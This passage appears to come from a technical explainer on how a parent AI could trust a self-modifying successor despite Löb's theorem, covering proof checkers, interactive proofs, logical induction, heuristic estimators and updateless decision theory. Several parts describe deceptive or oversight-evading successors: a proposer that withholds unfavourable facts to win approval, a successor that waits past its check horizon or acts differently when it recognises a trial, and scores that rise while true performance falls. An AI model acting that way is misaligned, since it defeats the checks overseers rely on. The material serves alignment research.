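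None of these repairs lets a parent predict any of its successor's actions. A parent using T−0 that certifies a puzzle solver using T−1 still doesn't know whether the solver will write 2 and 6 or 6 and 2, or whether its search will ever end.

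## Repairs for missing computation and information

If a proof exists but the parent cannot find it, or if the successor will observe something the parent cannot, the parent can have another program do the computation and still require a proof, or it can act on a probability instead. Adding new axioms is usually the wrong repair in these cases.

### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a parent can give the two jobs to different programs. A proposer, however intelligent, suggests an action along with a proof that the action is safe. A checker, which can be small and slow, allows the action only if every line of the proof is correct. Nobody has to trust the proposer or understand how it works. The suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's model is a proposer of this type. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces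 the design to LCF, a theorem prover of the 1970s, and finds it in modern proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq.

The split works because ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Suppose the proposer knows a thousand facts about an action and uses three of them to prove that the action is safe. If those three are true, the action is safe whatever the other 997 are. So the proposer cannot make an unsafe action pass by withholding facts.

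Estimates of expected utility are not monotonic, because each new fact can raise or lower them. Suppose an action has 100 side effects, each of which earns or costs $1, and the checker treats both as equally likely until it learns more. 40 of them earn money and 60 cost money, so the action loses $20. A proposer that wants approval proves only that the 40 earn money. The checker counts the other 60 as zero on average and estimates a gain of $40, even though every statement it received was true and its arithmetic was correct.

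A checker that knew how the proposer selects its facts could treat an omitted side effect as evidence of a loss. But it would then need a good model of a program cleverer than itself, which the split was supposed to make unnecessary. The checker could also demand a proof that all 100 effects together earn money, but no such proof exists for this action. Fallenstein and Soares similarly require a proof that one expected utility is at least as large as another. This restores monotonicity, but the axioms then have to specify the probabilities.

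With the split, the parent does not have to search for a proof of each action, but it cannot certify a successor with the same design. The parent can prove that such a successor acts only on checked proofs. However, it still needs the trust step to conclude that all the successor's actions are safe, and that step faces the same independence problem.

### Sensors that only the successor can read

In an earlier version of the register puzzle, a display shows the required sum and product only after the handover. A1 cannot know which numbers will be right, but it can give A0 a rule that mentions the reading. Write Safe(r, b) for "if the display shows r and A0 then performs b, either the registers match r or the default holds". The rule is:

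for every reading r and action b, if A0 performs b after reading r, then T proves Safe(r, b).

If the display shows 9 and 20, A0 can prove that writing 4 and 5 is safe, and A1 never needs the reading. It also doesn't need to check each possible reading, because one general statement covers them all: for every r and b, if T proves Safe(r, b), then Safe(r, b) holds.

This is the trust step with one more variable, so Löb's theorem still blocks it. The conditional rule therefore solves only the problem of missing information.

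The gauge reading has to stay in the condition of the statement the successor proves, rather than become an axiom. Suppose the successor at the floodgate has two gauges, one of them broken, and adds their readings to its axioms as facts about the river. The river is above 700,000 according to one axiom and below it according to the other. From this contradiction the successor can prove every sentence, including "opening the gate is safe" and "closing the gate is safe", so it is allowed to take any action. Under the conditional rule, the successor uses only the fact that one gauge shows 710,000 and the other 650,000, which is consistent. It needs a proof that some action is safe given both readings, and if it finds none, it does nothing.

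A conditional rule cannot establish that the gauge measures the river accurately, though. The parent can prove that the gate opens whenever the gauge reads above 700,000. To prove that it opens whenever the river is high, the parent also needs a premise about the gauge's accuracy, which has to come from someone who has tested the gauge.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. These factors were very hard to find, but anyone can check the multiplication on paper. The factors are a certificate, a short piece of data with which a weak checker can confirm a claim it could not have established alone. A parent can require its successor to deliver a certificate with each answer, and in the register puzzle the answer itself serves as the certificate.

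Other claims have no known short certificate. Suppose a successor receives 40 yes-or-no readings and claims that none of the 2⁴⁰ possible sequences leads to harm. One harmful sequence would refute the claim, but to confirm it the parent might have to check every sequence one at a time, which could take decades.

An interactive proof can close this gap. The checker asks the prover a series of random questions, and if the prover's claim is false, the checker will almost certainly catch a wrong answer. In one such method, the sum-check protocol from around 1990, the parent first translates the successor's code into a polynomial h that equals 1 for each harmful sequence and 0 for each harmless one. The claim is then that the values of h add up to 0. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so only remainders after division by p count.

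Suppose a successor has only two readings, x and y, and does harm only if both are 1. Then h(x, y) = xy, and the true total is 1. Suppose the successor claims the total is 0.

1. The parent asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The true answer is x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the false claim. The successor has to send something else, such as 1 − 2x, whose values 1 and −1 add up to 0.
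2. The parent picks a random number r and asks the successor to justify the value 1 − 2r. The true value is r. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at most one choice of r makes the two values equal. For any other r, the successor has a new false claim to defend.
3. The successor sends a polynomial in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 − 2r. The parent picks another random number s and calculates h(r, s) = rs for itself. Again, at most one choice of s hides the error.

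With 40 readings, there are 40 rounds. If no variable in h has a power above 3, a false claim survives with probability at most 120/p, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for p = 2⁶¹ − 1. The parent does little work, but the successor still has to add up all the cases. At a billion cases per second, each pass through them takes about 18 minutes. With a hundred readings, no machine could finish unless h had some convenient structure.

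The parent ends up with overwhelming evidence but no proof in T, so an agent that acts only on proofs could not use the evidence. A parent that does not require proof should be satisfied, because the total risk of accepting a false claim over a thousand handovers is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Neither method helps if the claim has no proof in the parent's theory. A certificate is convincing because the checker can expand it into a proof, so an independent claim has no certificate. The sum-check protocol covers only finitely many cases, but a successor that searches for contradictions forever takes infinitely many steps. A prover with a stronger theory doesn't help either. Suppose a prover that reasons in ZFC gives a parent that reasons in PA a proof that the search through PA's proofs never ends in harm. The parent can check the proof and conclude that ZFC proves the claim. To accept the claim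 itself, the parent has to trust ZFC, and PA gives it no grounds for that.

### Rewrites that carry their own proofs

Amin applies the split between proposer and checker to programs that rewrite themselves. In this design, a person, a search program or a language model proposes a change and submits evidence for it. A small trusted program called the gate checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the change. Computer scientists built self-modifying systems decades ago, but largely gave up on the most flexible ones because nobody could reason about what they would do after a change. Amin argues that such reasoning is now practical because proof assistants work at scale and language models can write the proofs.

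Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. The user's program is at the bottom level. The rules for running it are data one level up, where a program can change them, and the rules for that level are data on the level above. One proposal changes the rule for applying a function so that a number in the function's place multiplies its arguments. The expression (2 3 4) then gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The proposal comes with a Lean proof that the new rule is a conservative extension, meaning it preserves the behaviour the old rules already defined, so the gate admits it. Another proposal would double every numerical result, so that (+ 1 2) gave 6. The gate rejects it because it has no such proof.

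A conservative extension of a conservative extension is itself conservative, so the system keeps its original behaviour through any number of admitted changes. This gives a limited form of tiling without the Löbian obstacle. The gate receives every change and checks every proof, so it never has to approve in advance a successor that acts on proofs nobody has seen. However, every generation has to submit its changes to the gate.

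Independence can return when a change affects the gate. In Amin's tower, the gate's policy is data that a program can change through the gate one level up. A proposed new gate might accept proofs in the same theory that the upper gate uses. The upper gate then needs the trust step for that theory to certify in general that the new gate will admit only good changes. Amin lists the proof theory of iterated reflection among the open questions. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes more generally that when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, guarantees for the old mechanism need checking again.

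The designer also can't tell from a refusal why a change failed the gate. The doubling rule fails because it breaks an old program, as one short calculation shows. The gate would also refuse a harmless change if its proof were too long for the proposer to find, or if its safety were independent of Lean's theory, so the designer still has to test for each cause.

### Beliefs that are hard to exploit

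The remaining repairs do not require proof. Ordinary probability theory is little help to a parent that lacks computation, because it gives probability 1 to everything the axioms imply. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed logical induction as an alternative. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while a separate program slowly lists the theorems of T.

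Demski and colleagues explain the idea through Dutch books, sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. A standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them is open to a Dutch book. The argument assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the person betting. If the bookmaker has done more computing, even a sensible person will accept losing bets. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit.

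The exact criterion treats each probability as a price. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares each day at the inductor's prices, using computing time polynomial in n on day n. We value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the prices if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices meet the criterion if no trader can exploit them.

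We can apply this to a logical inductor's beliefs about the successor that searches for contradictions in T. If T is Σ1-sound, the claim that this successor never pulls its lever is independent of T. Suppose the price of the claim fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price first dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit. T never refutes the claim, so it would always remain possible that all these shares pay out. The trader would therefore exploit the prices, which the criterion rules out, so the price cannot fall towards zero.

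The same argument applies to the claim's negation, so the price can't approach $1 either. It settles somewhere between $0 and $1, so independence still leaves a doubt that more computation never removes. The parent at least has a number to act on, but the criterion doesn't guarantee that the number will be high.

Logical induction handles bounded claims much better. Suppose that on day n the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that the successor does no harm in its first 2ⁿ steps. If T is consistent, it proves each of these claims, though the calculation may take far longer than the inductor has. The inductor's probabilities for them still approach 1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying shares in underpriced theorems. A parent with a computation gap can therefore use logical induction to gain confidence in these claims without finishing the calculations.

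Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a self-trust theorem about the inductor's later probabilities. Conditional on its probability for φ being above 90% on some later day, the inductor's present probability for φ is at least about 90%. This is Vingean trust, because the inductor hasn't yet computed the later probability. The theorem blurs the 90% threshold slightly to avoid paradoxical sentences about exact probabilities, much as the 2013 reflection principle does.

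The theorem holds only in the limit, for sequences of sentences that a program can generate quickly. It guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day, and Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also does not cover a successor with different code, or show that the inductor's later self will choose good actions. A parent could be right to trust its successor's opinion about which bridges are safe and still not know whether the successor will cross a safe one.

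### Heuristic arguments in place of proofs

A logical inductor learns from the theorems it sees. Christiano and colleagues, whose work gave the 63% estimate for SHA-256, look for a program that evaluates arguments instead. A proof checker accepts a claim, rejects it or leaves it undecided. A heuristic estimator would take a claim and any number of informal arguments and always return a best guess between 0 and 1. A parent could then have a reasoned estimate of a successor's safety long before it found a proof.

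Number theorists already reason like this. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and so infinitely many in total. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

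The same argument would also predict infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A heuristic estimate can thus assign certainty to a false claim until someone points out a connection between the events it treats as independent. An estimator therefore has to use a set of arguments, whereas a single proof is enough to settle a claim.

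Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should return the value of a constant unchanged, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should take account of proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or rearranges the arguments. It should also treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

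They know of no estimator that has all six, and simple attempts fail. One attempt takes proofs of upper and lower limits on a quantity and returns the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint estimator assigns probability ½ to each of the four combinations. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is correct.

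The selective proposer with its 40 favourable facts could mislead even a good estimator. Christiano and colleagues do not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, so a clever successor might choose valid arguments that make the estimate worse. The parent could look for counterarguments, but a much more capable successor would probably find more arguments than the parent could.

Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to a heuristic estimator, because the theorem concerns a system that draws final conclusions and accepts, as a general rule, that they are true. An estimator could hold the weaker, revisable belief that its later estimates will be right on average. But without an estimator that has the six properties, nobody can show that a heuristic estimator would trust itself or a successor.

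Assuming independence would also cause problems here. A crude estimator might treat "the lever stays put at every step" as an infinite list of independent events and multiply their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues point out that such an estimator gives almost every universal claim a probability of 0. A parent that used it would reject the harmless successor that searches for contradictions, and no proof in T could reverse that decision.

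### A tiling theorem without proofs

Demski and colleagues take a more direct approach to tiling. They ask when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to rewrite itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, shows why this matters for tiling. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary agent refuses once it has seen heads, since paying then only loses $10. Before the toss, it would therefore like to rewrite itself into an agent that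 pays. A UDT agent already pays on heads, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. It never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if the environment is fair, meaning that only its behaviour affects the outcome. This is because a policy with rewriting steps is worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without them. But the result doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle, since the agent works out everything it will ever do in advance.

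An agent that uses the older UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the present observation and is uncertain about its other choices. Theorem 3 states that such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a rewrite changes the agent's response to just one other observation, and the new response is not itself a rewrite.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then making the new response anyway.
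- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects the later half of its best pair of actions to be worth at least as much as if it knew which action that was.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the best later action considered alone is also the later half of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, whatever action that produces.

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself now so that it will later perform c. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewrite itself now and performing c later, which can't be worth more than the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent does at least as well if the later action is described only as "the later half of the best pair". By Action Coordination, this is the action that UDT 1.0 will choose, and by Knowledge of Decision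 Procedure the agent is already certain to take it. So the rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary action now.

The agent reaches this conclusion without working out its later action, as the Vingean principle requires. Löb's theorem does not interfere because the agent proves nothing about its successor. Faith in Joint Argmax, the general assumption that the later choice will be good, has much the same role as the trust step. Whether a particular program meets the assumptions is a separate question. For example, the claim that the program's search for the best action always finishes is unbounded, so T may not settle it.

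Demski and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the theorem. Real self-modifications change more than one response. The assumptions also contain expectations about the agent's own expectations, which need a theory of self-reference such as the one from 2013, and no program can compute those probabilities. Their most serious objection is to Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires an agent to know how good its best move will be before it knows the move. They call this "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The theorem also shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer a rewrite, so an indifferent agent may still carry one out.

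### Attempts to drop logical omniscience

A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would know the value of its best move in advance. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unrefereed manuscript, therefore treats omniscience as an assumption of the theorem, although it isn't named among the five, and tries to remove it. In its version, the agent faces its decisions repeatedly and learns the value of each pair of actions from experience.

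The manuscript assigns an error term to each of three conditions: Faith in Joint Argmax, Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure. If the errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent prefers a rewrite by at most 0.04. Under further conditions, the average error over all rounds tends to zero as the agent learns.

An average error that tends to zero still allows infinitely many failures. Suppose the agent makes the largest possible error, 1, in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no error in the other rounds. By round one million it has made a thousand such errors, but its average error is only 0.001 and keeps falling. A vanishing average therefore gives little assurance to a parent that fears one catastrophic rewrite, and none about a handover that happens only once.

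The main version of the result also needs a condition on how the agent's choices are related. In the manuscript's example, one present action is better than another whatever happens later, worth 0.9 against 0.8 in the good case and 0.2 against 0.1 in the bad case. But an agent that takes the better action always ends up in the bad case, and one that takes the worse action ends up in the good case, so the better action is worth 0.2 and the worse one 0.8. The manuscript's main condition excludes such connections between the present action and the later case. One way to relax it is to require the agent to explore, but a parent cannot safely explore rewrites if a bad one might be irreversible.

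Demski and colleagues plan to build on logical induction, but a UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. They therefore want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a biased coin and first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor decides whether to pay the agent by considering what it would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to make an agent this flexible about mathematical facts it works out by thinking.

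In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski writes that choosing the next tiling theorem to aim for has been difficult. Demski counts the choice of a starting point, including which mathematical truths the agent should know from the beginning, among the main philosophical questions for UDT. An agent that starts out knowing Con(T) already has a repair for independence, but one that doesn't will not become certain of Con(T) by learning the theorems of T.

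### What unlimited computing power leaves unsolved

A parent that could complete any finite calculation instantly would no longer need certificates or interactive proofs. But the floodgate's parent would still not know tonight's reading, and the parent of the solver working on the insoluble puzzle still could not finish following its search, which never ends.

Agents can also fail to coordinate with themselves. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. Because a UDT 1.0 agent knows which press it is making, it treats the two presses as separate decisions. If it is 90% confident that its other press will be red, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1, so it presses red. If it could rewrite itself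 at the first press to make the second green, it would do so, because it would then expect $10. UDT 1.0 therefore doesn't tile here, even though the agent understands the game perfectly. The Action Coordination assumption rules out cases like this.

Computing power also cannot replace the assumption that the environment is fair. If the environment pays a million dollars to any agent that deletes its safety rules, an agent that maximises money has a reason to delete them. Even agents with a reflective oracle, which supplies answers that no program could compute, are vulnerable to the procrastination paradox.

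### Trust over a bounded horizon

Instead of a permanent guarantee, a parent could accept approximate trust over a bounded horizon, requiring only that the successor do harm within its next H steps with probability at most ε. If the parent's axioms specify the successor's program, H and the probabilities of the program's finitely many possible inputs, then checking this requirement is a finite calculation. T can therefore prove or refute the claim, so it isn't independent of T, though the calculation may be far too long to carry out.

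If T is consistent, the successor that searches for contradictions passes the check for every horizon H. A dangerous successor that waits H + 1 steps before acting also passes the check for that H. The parent must therefore arrange a new check before the horizon ends, and count any attempt to escape or disable that check as harm. If daily checks each allow a one-in-a-million risk, the total risk over ten years is at most about 0.4%. The independence problem returns if the parent also wants to prove today that every future check will succeed, because that claim has no finite horizon.

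The parent also needs a way to estimate ε. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that builders of self-improving language-model systems have given up on proving that changes are beneficial and rely on statistical evidence instead. STOP, a program that improves its own code, judges changes by their results on external benchmarks. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most one in a million, a parent would need about three million independent trial runs without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the successor will work, and a successor that could recognise a trial might behave differently in it.

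Moser and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about self-improvement in general. They argue that only restrictions such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals can close the gap that self-reference opens, and that a better proxy for success cannot. Their own example of agents whose bounded scores rise while their true scores fall shows the risk in this repair. A parent that checks only the next H steps may approve a long series of successors, each safe until its next check, while performance on the tasks the parent cares about most, which take longer than H steps, gets worse with every handover.
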